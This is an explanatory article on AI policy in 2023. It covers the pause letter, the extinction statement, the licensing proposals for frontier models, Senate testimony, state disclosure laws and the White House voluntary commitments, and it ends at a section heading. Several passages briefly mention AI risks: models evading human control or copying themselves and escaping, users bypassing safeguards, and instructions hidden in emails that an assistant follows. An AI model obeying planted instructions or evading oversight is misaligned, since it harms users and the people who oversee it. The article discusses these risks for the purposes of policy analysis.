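# AI policy in 2023: the actors, the proposals and the gaps in government capacity in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

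## Who made AI policy in 2023, and what they disagreed about

AI policy covers the laws, standards, public bodies and company pledges that shape how developers build AI and people use it. Until 2022 most of it dealt with particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, recognises faces or reads medical scans. In 2023 officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union turned to the large general models underlying such products. Within about twelve months, they and the leading developers settled on most of the policy instruments still in use: public pledges by companies, duties to report very large training runs, state institutes that test models, EU rules for general-purpose models, and companies' own safety policies.

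### From ChatGPT to the summer of 2023

In November 2022 OpenAI, a developer in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free. Competitors hurried to follow. According to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, declared a race when he put the same technology into the Bing search engine, while Google's management called a "Code Red" and fast-tracked its reviews to get products out sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, said the new debate about regulation arose because many tools had reached the public at once and companies were racing to build more powerful ones.

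In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and let researchers apply for a copy. Within a week users had posted the model on several websites, against Meta's terms. In March a Stanford group spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later research found that this kind of imitation falls short of the larger model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that set out the case for regulating the most capable models, describes both episodes. They mattered a good deal for policy because a fairly capable model was circulating, and could not be recalled, before most legislators had tried a chatbot.

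Governments had earlier work to build on. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Policy Tracker* (2023) lists US federal measures from 2020 onward. It disputes the story that policymakers were starting from scratch, but also finds that follow-through and enforceability varied widely between agencies.

### The terms

Much of the argument was about definitions, because a legal definition determines who has a duty. A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, such as the language model inside a chatbot. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023), from a London research body, treated "general-purpose AI" as another name for foundation models. CCIA Europe's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), from a technology trade association, treated foundation models as only one part of general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act eventually used the term *general-purpose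 AI model*, which means roughly what others call a foundation model.

Anderljung and colleagues defined a *frontier model* as a foundation model that is at least as capable as the best then available and might pose severe risks to public safety. The definition required only that a model might pose such risks, because they wanted precautions to apply before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. Their examples of danger included helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon and evading human control. They thought the models on the market in July 2023 were not yet that dangerous but that the next generation could be. They excluded narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted law would suit those systems better. The US executive order of October 2023 used a related term, *dual-use foundation model*, for a foundation model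 that performs well at tasks posing serious security risks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

A company cannot tell from these definitions whether its next model falls under them, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted that theirs was too imprecise for a statute. *Training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is appealing because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can confidently predict what the finished model will be able to do. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. It works only as a first filter, since better data or a better algorithm can produce the same performance with less compute.

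*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The LLaMA leak mattered because anyone who has a model's weights can run it.

Two kinds of test recur. In *red-teaming*, people systematically try to make a model fail or do harm. In the narrower *dangerous-capability evaluation*, testers check whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues proposed standards that relied on such evaluations, but said that no robust and comprehensive set of them existed in mid-2023.

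A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public pledge that no law enforces. *Licensing* requires a company to get a regulator's permission before developing or releasing a covered model. An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate.

### Who held which lever

| Where | Body | Lever in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| US | White House | Orders to federal agencies; the standing to summon company chiefs |
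| US | Commerce Department | Technical standards, public consultations, export controls |
| US | Sector agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission | Enforcement of existing law on consumers, competition, health and so on |
| US | Congress | New statutes; the agencies' budgets |
| UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Policy papers, draft laws, spending |
| UK | Existing regulators, for instance of data protection, finance and communications | Enforcement of existing law, each in its own field |
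| UK | Prime Minister's office | Political priority, quick money, invitations to foreign leaders |
| EU | Commission | The right to propose EU laws; requests to standards bodies |
| EU | Parliament | Amendment and approval of the Commission's proposal |
| EU | Council, made up of member states' ministers | Amendment and approval, jointly with Parliament |
| Industry | Leading developers | Decisions to train, test and release; knowledge of what their models can do |

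The EU began 2023 ahead of the United States and the United Kingdom because it already had a bill in progress, the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. In the United States, only Congress could create a new regulator or a broad new set of duties, so the White House relied on persuasion and on powers it had under older statutes. British ministers could have introduced a bill but chose to begin with the regulators they already had.

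The US, the UK and the EU were all at an early stage of working out the technical content of any rules. Anderljung and colleagues listed what existed by July 2023. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had published a framework for managing AI risk, and another Commerce agency had asked the public how to support independent checking of AI systems. The UK had an AI standards hub. The European Commission had asked European standards bodies to write standards for the coming AI Act. Little of this was specific to the most advanced models.

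The most influential developers were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Their influence came from having the models, since officials mostly learned what a model could do from the company selling it.

Policy ideas came from think tanks, academics and campaign groups. *Frontier AI Regulation* shows how closely these overlapped with industry. Its 24 listed contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as people from universities, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, though the paper notes that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. This overlap could mean that the people who understood the technology worked at the companies, so any serious proposal needed them, or that firms were drafting their own regulation; both readings are plausible. According to *Advanced AI Governance*,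 a long literature review of the field, researchers had done more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals, which left officials with few texts they could adopt.

### The pause letter

The most prominent demand of the spring came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and published on the 28th, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If companies would not agree to it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance.

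Further down, the letter made other proposals that drew less attention: new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. These were much closer than the pause to what governments went on to discuss.

Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Elon Musk both signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The institute also advertised Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the writer Yuval Noah Harari as signatories. Counts of signatures vary. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 on 31 March, and Struckman and Kupiec wrote of more than 50,000 within two months. The institute's page shows 31,810, which is probably the safer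 number.

Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed the letter, heard from 37 and spoke with 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. The study was a course paper without peer review, and its sample was small and self-selected, so its findings can't be generalized to the thousands of people who signed. It is still decent evidence that the letter's supporters were not all convinced that extinction was near.

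Critics replied within days, including several whose research the institute had cited. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of language models, told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. This is a real defect because the proposal depends on verification. She and her co-authors published a longer reply through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group. They argued that the harms of AI come from what people and corporations do with it now, including exploiting workers, taking data on a mass scale and concentrating power. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the technology. They asked for rules that force companies to disclose training data and model architectures. They agreed with the original proposal about watermarking and about not leaving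 such decisions to unelected technology executives.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more technical case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each danger the institute named, they offered a more mundane one that already existed. They argued that distributing propaganda is harder than writing it, and that the nearer problem is people trusting plausible errors. The news site CNET, for example, used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found mistakes in 41. They also thought that states could not contain AI as they do nuclear weapons, because the software was getting cheaper every month and a model built on LLaMA already ran on a 2020 laptop.

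Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks deserve serious attention. Musk's foundation is a major donor to the institute, but Tegmark denied that the campaign served Musk by slowing OpenAI down.

### The extinction statement

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence with fewer details to dispute. It ranks reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but does not propose a pause or any other measure. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice the concern and to show them how many others shared it.

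The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement passed that test. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on 30 May, the day it was released. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, along with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, professors from Chinese universities and a member of the US Congress, Ted Lieu. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

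Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published the best reply the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed should close their data centres and hand them to governments. If the danger is further off and depends on a scientific advance, they argued, harms already under way are more urgent. They added that a reckless or malicious person using AI would become dangerous well before any rogue machine did, and that the executives were calling for rules that would cement their own power.

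The dilemma is a stronger objection to the executives than to the argument. Even a distant or unlikely risk can justify early work if preparation takes years. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made this point in the center's press release, using the example of pandemics, which few people worried about before COVID-19. But the need to prepare does not show that extinction should be the top priority, and the one-sentence statement gave officials no help in deciding what to do right away.

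### Where the camps divided

Nearly everyone in the dispute over AI's present harms and future severe risks said that both mattered, but they disagreed about which should get more attention. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which helps technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists control the discussion. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* opened with existing harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. On the other side, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing today's problems could help prevent extinction threats.

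The dispute depends on whether work on present harms and work on existential risks compete for the same resources. Audits, disclosure and liability serve both, which is why people on opposing sides demanded them. But legislative time and research money are limited. Partly for that reason, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) favored focusing on urgent present harms, and the question was still open two years later. The Future of Life Institute, which had earlier sought a pause, called in a 2025 statement for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

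One disagreement was whether to regulate uses of AI or the models themselves. Rules for uses put duties on whoever applies AI to a task such as diagnosis or lending. The EU's 2021 draft mainly took this approach. AI Snake Oil favoured a similar approach through product safety and consumer protection, because harms and remedies differ so much between a search engine and a medical tool. It also predicted that new risks would come mainly from the thousands of applications that companies were building around models.

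Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why this would leave a gap at the frontier. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer has not noticed. Safeguards in a released model are unreliable, since users find prompts that get around them, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. Models also spread through open release, imitation or theft, and theft can happen before any product exists. If they are right, some of the harm arises before there is any use to regulate, and a firm that builds a product on the model may be unable to fix the model. They wanted model rules in addition to other AI regulation, so the practical dispute was whether the extra rules were worth the burden.

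People disagreed about whether to create new bodies to regulate AI or rely on existing ones. The Future of Life Institute wanted new authorities, and the European Parliament's version of the AI Act included an AI Office. Others thought existing legal powers were being neglected. Sarah Myers West, in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, complained that hypothetical risks distract from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had just warned AI companies about false claims for their products. An existing agency can act at once and has lawyers who know its statute, but it tends to lack authority over a general model that is not yet part of a bank's or hospital's product. The debate also involved worries about innovation, although some analysts described in the Congressional Research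 Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reject the choice between regulation and innovation and prefer a mix of approaches fitted to the technology and its application.

**Open or restricted release.** A developer can publish a model's weights, or keep them and sell access through a website or programming interface. Anderljung and colleagues called open release a potentially important public good because it cuts costs and lets academics study large models, which helps the public hold developers to account. They still wanted developers to hold back potentially dangerous frontier models until someone had shown that release was safe, much as security researchers give a company time to patch a flaw before they publish it. AI Snake Oil warned that alarm about capabilities would lead companies to lock models down, making it harder for outside researchers to find and fix security holes.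 Opponents of restriction cited LLaMA as proof that containment was hopeless, while supporters cited it as proof that a release decision is final and so deserves more care. These positions are compatible, since a state that cannot recall a released model can still take a position on the release of future ones.

### What a public body needs

Whatever the outcome of these disputes, somebody in government would have to carry out the resulting policy. *Regulatory capacity* is the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and access to information that a public body needs for its task. It falls under four headings, and a body can be strong in one and have almost nothing in another.

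*Staff* means people who can read a developer's safety report and see what is missing from it. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), prepared for a hearing in October 2023, listed among its questions how to train the workforce that US leadership in AI would require. Anderljung and colleagues point out that regulators in other fields often borrow expertise from industry. But an agency that borrows all of its expertise cannot independently check what industry says. Phillip Isola, an MIT researcher who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that the US government would "probably mess it up, but it's better than ignoring it".

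Governments need *money* to hire those people in competition with private employers, and to pay for computers. Creating a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so a public tester can work with a smaller budget than a developer's. Its funding has to continue after it is first announced.

Some powers are weak, such as publishing the names of firms that break a standard. Stronger powers let an authority fine those firms or bar them from the market, and a licensing regime lets it withhold permission in the first place. An authority may be able to demand information without being able to stop a release, or the reverse.

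*Access* is the heading most specific to AI, because a few companies hold so much of the information a regulator would want. Anderljung and colleagues described four ways to get that information: voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. By mid-2023 governments had made little use of any of them for AI, and most of the outside information about models came from non-governmental groups. An agency that collects details of frontier models must also protect them, because it becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal them.

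The headings depend on one another. An agency with powers and no staff can demand documents but has nobody to assess them. Even excellent testers must wait for a model's public release if they have no earlier access, and a company that grants access voluntarily can end it.

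## The proposal to license developers of the most capable models

Licensing would have required more of a government than any other policy under discussion in 2023, because officials would have had to decide, before anything had gone wrong, whether a company could train or release a model. Anderljung and colleagues set out the fullest version of the idea in July 2023. They treated licensing as the strictest of several options and warned that it might be too burdensome for the models then on sale.

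Eight of the 24 authors listed a post at an AI developer or its research arm: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI. A ninth worked on the paper while a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These companies would have been among the first to need a licence and among the best able to afford one, so it is worth checking where the argument suits them.

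### The case for acting before release

The white paper argues that rules covering only the uses of AI leave gaps because of three problems, which it calls unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, but a particular skill can appear suddenly. The paper gives modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, and acknowledges that other researchers dispute the pattern. Its argument can hold even if they are right, because abilities also change after release. Users found that language models do better on many problems when the prompt tells them to reason step by step, and a model with a calculator and a search engine outperforms the same model alone. A test on release day therefore shows roughly the minimum that people will later get out of the model.

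Deployment safety is the problem of keeping a released model from doing harm. It is difficult because safeguards are unreliable and because the harm often depends on context that the developer cannot see. For example, the same copywriting skill can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

New results commonly proliferated within one or two years, as other groups matched or improved on them. DeepMind seems to have had a better language model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Outside researchers took two years to release an open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Anderljung and colleagues say that their cases are not necessarily typical and that some may be beneficial. The list is therefore evidence of how quickly results can spread, but little evidence of whether the spread is dangerous.

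These problems make each other worse, because by the time someone discovers a dangerous capability that nobody had tested for, copies of the model may have spread too widely to be recalled. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to cover development and release as well as the period after release.

### From safety standards to a licence

They proposed three building blocks: safety standards, visibility into AI development for regulators, and some means of making companies comply.

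The standards would begin as good practice at the companies and could later become law. Academics, safety experts and consumer representatives would help write them. Under the initial standards, developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. They would also have outside experts test it, follow a fixed protocol for setting the terms of release according to the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment when new information came in. The proposal also included some less mature practices for frontier models, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between one model and the next.

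Many experts already agreed on these basics. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that the leading labs should assess risks before deployment, and 98% that they should commission outside audits and red-teaming. The survey is too small to settle much, but it suggests that the dispute was mainly about who should enforce the standards.

The mildest way to enforce safety standards was voluntary certification, which Anderljung and colleagues thought insufficient for frontier models. A supervisory authority could instead punish violations after they occurred, or a company could be required to get a licence in advance. A *deployment licence* would resemble drug approval, where a company must show adequate test results before it can sell. A *development licence* would be required before training. Anderljung and colleagues saw reasons for both. A deployment licence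 alone would not address the theft of a model before release, or models that a company uses internally for months or never offers to the public.

Some other industries require permission at the development stage, though this is less common. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them. The Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register with the government, undergo security checks and submit to inspections.

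Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They asked governments to immediately develop standards and consider gaining more visibility.

### The idea in the Senate

Congress had discussed licensing two months before the white paper appeared. On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript of the hearing, *Transcript*, the same day.

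Altman went further in his spoken testimony than in his written testimony. In the written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. A licensing requirement would let the government refuse permission for a model, whereas registration would only inform it that the model exists. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that he was open to either a US or a global agency.

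Marcus also favoured review before release, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer would have to make a case that the benefits outweigh the harms. He wanted the agency to keep monitoring products and to be able to recall them. Montgomery opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI. Senator Lindsey Graham, who had compared AI to nuclear power plants, pressed her on licensing, and she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

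Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme that could cover such a vast technology. Altman answered that licensing was for the much more powerful systems he expected later, not the current models. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a statute would define those systems. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but he preferred thresholds based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel biological agents. His own products did not yet fall under the regime he described, which made it easier for him to support.

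In September 2023 the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a one-page Bipartisan Framework for a US AI Act. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The senators also wanted Congress to make companies liable for harm and to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from suits over their users' posts, does not protect AI developers. Although both proposals use the word "licence", the framework covered a model already on the market, and some narrow systems that Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left out.

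Between September and December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, for senators, executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. At the first, attended by Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. By his account everyone raised a hand, but the question did not specify what that role should be. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI research. It did not propose a licence and left the regulatory questions to the Senate's committees.

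### One application, from training plan to release

No agency ever ran such a scheme, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose Congress has adopted both kinds of licence, along with the standards that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, and a company wants to train a general-purpose assistant.

The agency first has to establish whether the model falls under the law. The white paper floated a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The company plans to run 25,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, for 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 231 days:

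25,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2 × 10⁷) = 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The training run is twice the threshold, so the company needs a development licence. An official can do this calculation and check it against chip purchases and electricity bills.

The agency would next compare the new run with the largest model that testers have found safe. If that model used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new run uses four times as much compute. If the company has also found a training method that gets twice as much out of each operation, the effective increase is eightfold. To know this, the agency would need details of the algorithm, which the company would regard as a trade secret. The agency would also want results from small trial versions, to see what skills the full model might develop, and evidence that the company can protect the weights from theft.

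Training takes months, and developers usually save copies of the model along the way. The agency could require tests on those copies to catch dangerous capabilities before training ends. Someone would then have to decide which results are bad enough to stop a run that has already cost a great deal of money.

Suppose the finished assistant can help scientists design vaccines but, without strong safeguards, can also predict which pathogen variants would escape vaccine immunity. The white paper gives this example. The agency has to assess how much the model adds to what a person could already do with textbooks and a search engine, because the white paper counts a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk. This assessment requires biologists as well as computer scientists. Outside testers also need enough time and access, since a shallow test can give false assurance.

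The release decision depends on which of four categories the model is in. If testers find no severe risk, the frontier rules add no restrictions. If the results are inconclusive, the company might have to keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch the model closely for perhaps twelve months. If the risk is severe and nobody can reduce it with enough confidence, the company must not release the model and should consider deleting it. The vaccine assistant is in the fourth category, for models with some severe risks and some safe uses. The company could release it with identity checks on customers, limits on *fine-tuning* (further training on a customer's own data) and close monitoring. Before agreeing, the agency would have to judge whether those safeguards would withstand deliberate attempts to break them.

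Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a lighter assessment after release, every three months or so and before any large update. If users later find a way around the safeguards, the company must be able to withdraw the model quickly.

The questions get harder as the application proceeds. Calculating the compute total takes only arithmetic, but the later decisions depend on tests that were still immature in 2023 and on staff the federal government mostly lacked.

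### The objections

Hawley complained that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Marcus worried that burdensome rules could achieve little except to keep small companies out. Altman replied that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences. They suggested making officials wait before joining firms they had regulated, rotating officials between posts, subsidising smaller developers and acting against abuse of market dominance. They also noted that compute is expensive, so a company that uses enough to cross a high threshold can probably afford to comply.

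That reply holds for start-ups that build products on other companies' models, since they would never need a licence. It is weaker for a firm trying to catch up with the leaders, because such a firm would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warned that licensing could consolidate the market in this way and also impede useful safety research by groups with less money.

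Licensing is harder to apply to open models than its supporters admitted. Altman told the senators several times that he did not want to slow down open-source work, and an exemption below the threshold would protect most of it. But a developer that publishes the weights of a model above the threshold can't meet several of the conditions in the example. It can't check the identity of people who download a copy from someone else, and it can't withdraw that copy. A licence with those conditions amounts to a ban on open release for the models it covers.

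A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also leaves a loophole just below it. One developer could publish a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another could add 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training, which would bring the total above the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for the open release of models up to one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. This would address the loophole, but a rule that reached down to 10²⁴ FLOP would affect many more developers than the handful at the frontier.

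Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every year. After three years, a developer can match what once took 10²⁶ FLOP with an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10²⁵, and the model escapes the rule. To address this, the white paper proposed a threshold that falls by formula as models improve on standard tests. But society may also get better at defending itself, which is a reason to exempt some models. The formula doesn't account for that, so someone has to review the threshold regularly. Altman's preferred capability thresholds would stay relevant longer, but nobody can apply them before training, so compute is still the more workable trigger for a development licence.

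The most fundamental doubt about licensing is whether any agency could judge a model's safety. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examined the technical and institutional feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. According to Stanford HAI's November 2023 summary of the paper, licensing requires a dedicated agency, along with clear criteria for who must apply or standards for tests before release, all of which would take months if not years to set up.

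Supporters of licensing had already conceded much of this. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that evaluations should, among other things, be consistent across models, rely little on the tester's judgment and strongly indicate whether a danger is present. They said that the methods of 2023 lacked many of these qualities, and an agency would have had no established standard for deciding whether a model passed. OpenAI's preparations for GPT-4 show the state of the art at the time. Altman described more than six months of testing and improvement, but he called the outside check on whether the model could act autonomously "preliminary".

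Blumenthal, who favoured licensing, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em".

Government can license a company instead of each model, much as it licenses banks, and then examine how the company tests and secures what it builds. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended a compatible approach, though they were writing about regulation in general. They would start with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and move to more specific rules over time. They assumed that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Because they also assumed that regulators have limited expertise and access to information,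 they called for governments to build capacity urgently.

This reduces the technical expertise the agency needs but does not eliminate the need for it. A well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, and an official who cannot evaluate the model has to rely on the company's account of it. Guha and colleagues thought that careful design could reduce the mismatch between what AI rules are meant to do and what they actually do. They also noted that disclosure, registration and auditing raise many of the same concerns, which is a fair point in favour of licensing. But an agency that mishandles a disclosure usually just misses some information, while one that mishandles a licence may block a useful product or officially approve a dangerous one.

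### Lawsuits and existing regulators as alternatives

Hawley suggested at the hearing that the government "just let people sue you". Congress would create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, alone or as part of a class action. The government would not need to predict which models were dangerous, and the fear of a very large judgment would give companies a reason to be careful. According to Hendrix, Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that the law has gaps, for example where someone spreads misinformation on a large scale but no single false statement does measurable damage. He wanted to keep lawsuits as an option without relying on them.

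Whether liability or licensing is the better remedy depends on the harm. A patient who receives bad medical advice from a chatbot can identify the product and the injury, and a court can award money. If someone started a pandemic with a model's help, the victims may never be able to trace the cause, and the losses would be larger than any company could pay. Anderljung and colleagues aimed their proposal at harms so serious that remedies after the event would not be enough. Someone who thinks such harms are unlikely will find liability sufficient and a licence wasteful. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework included both liability and licensing, which makes sense if one expects both kinds of harm.

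Montgomery preferred to rely on the regulators that already oversee particular uses, because they could act immediately and she feared that arguments over a new agency would delay action on present problems. Senator Christopher Coons objected that these bodies were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono argued that because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, a rule based on its use gives the developer little guidance. IBM sold AI mainly to other businesses, so a regime built around uses suited it, much as high thresholds suited OpenAI's call to leave smaller developers alone.

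### Disclosure laws in place of a licence

By early October 2026 Congress had not created a federal licence. Hawley and Blumenthal came closest to reviving the idea in September 2025 with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and would fine those who did not at least $1 million a day.

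According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, the White House urged Congress in a March 2026 legislative framework to set a uniform national standard, and a June 2026 executive order on voluntary model-sharing stated that it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

States passed their own laws, which mostly required disclosure. California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure the white paper had given as an example. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law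 also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 relies on disclosure and audit and, like the New York and California laws, does not require a licence. The federal effort to replace state rules with a national standard could override all three laws.

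The developer of the hypothetical vaccine assistant would face a much simpler process under California's law. It could start its 231-day training run, and later release the model, without anyone's permission. It would assess the model by the methods in its own published framework and, at release, post a report summarising the results and the role of outside evaluators. It would also send the state's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of any catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If a critical safety incident occurred, the company would normally have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

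## The White House voluntary commitments

The White House could not license AI developers without a new law, but it could ask them to make public commitments. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on generative AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

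The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the pledges outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which the government rescinded.

### The eight commitments

The first two commitments dealt with safety. Companies would have their own staff and independent experts red-team every major public release of a new model within scope. The tests would give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical systems; whether a model could copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments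 about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. They would join a forum for developing common standards.

Two more commitments dealt with security. Companies would protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models from outside attackers and their own staff. They would also use bounties, contests or prizes to encourage outsiders to responsibly report weaknesses, including unsafe model behaviour.

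The White House grouped the last four commitments under public trust. Companies would develop watermarks or other ways to trace AI-generated audio and images. They would publish reports on their models' capabilities, failures, appropriate uses and safety test results. They would prioritize research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy. Finally, they would support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and help students, workers and citizens understand the technology.

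Some of the commitments are easy to check, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. But they never specify how much red-teaming is enough, and the promise to protect children could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. The watermarking promise applied only to systems that a company introduced after it had developed a watermark, so a company that took longer to develop one also postponed its duty.

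### Which models counted

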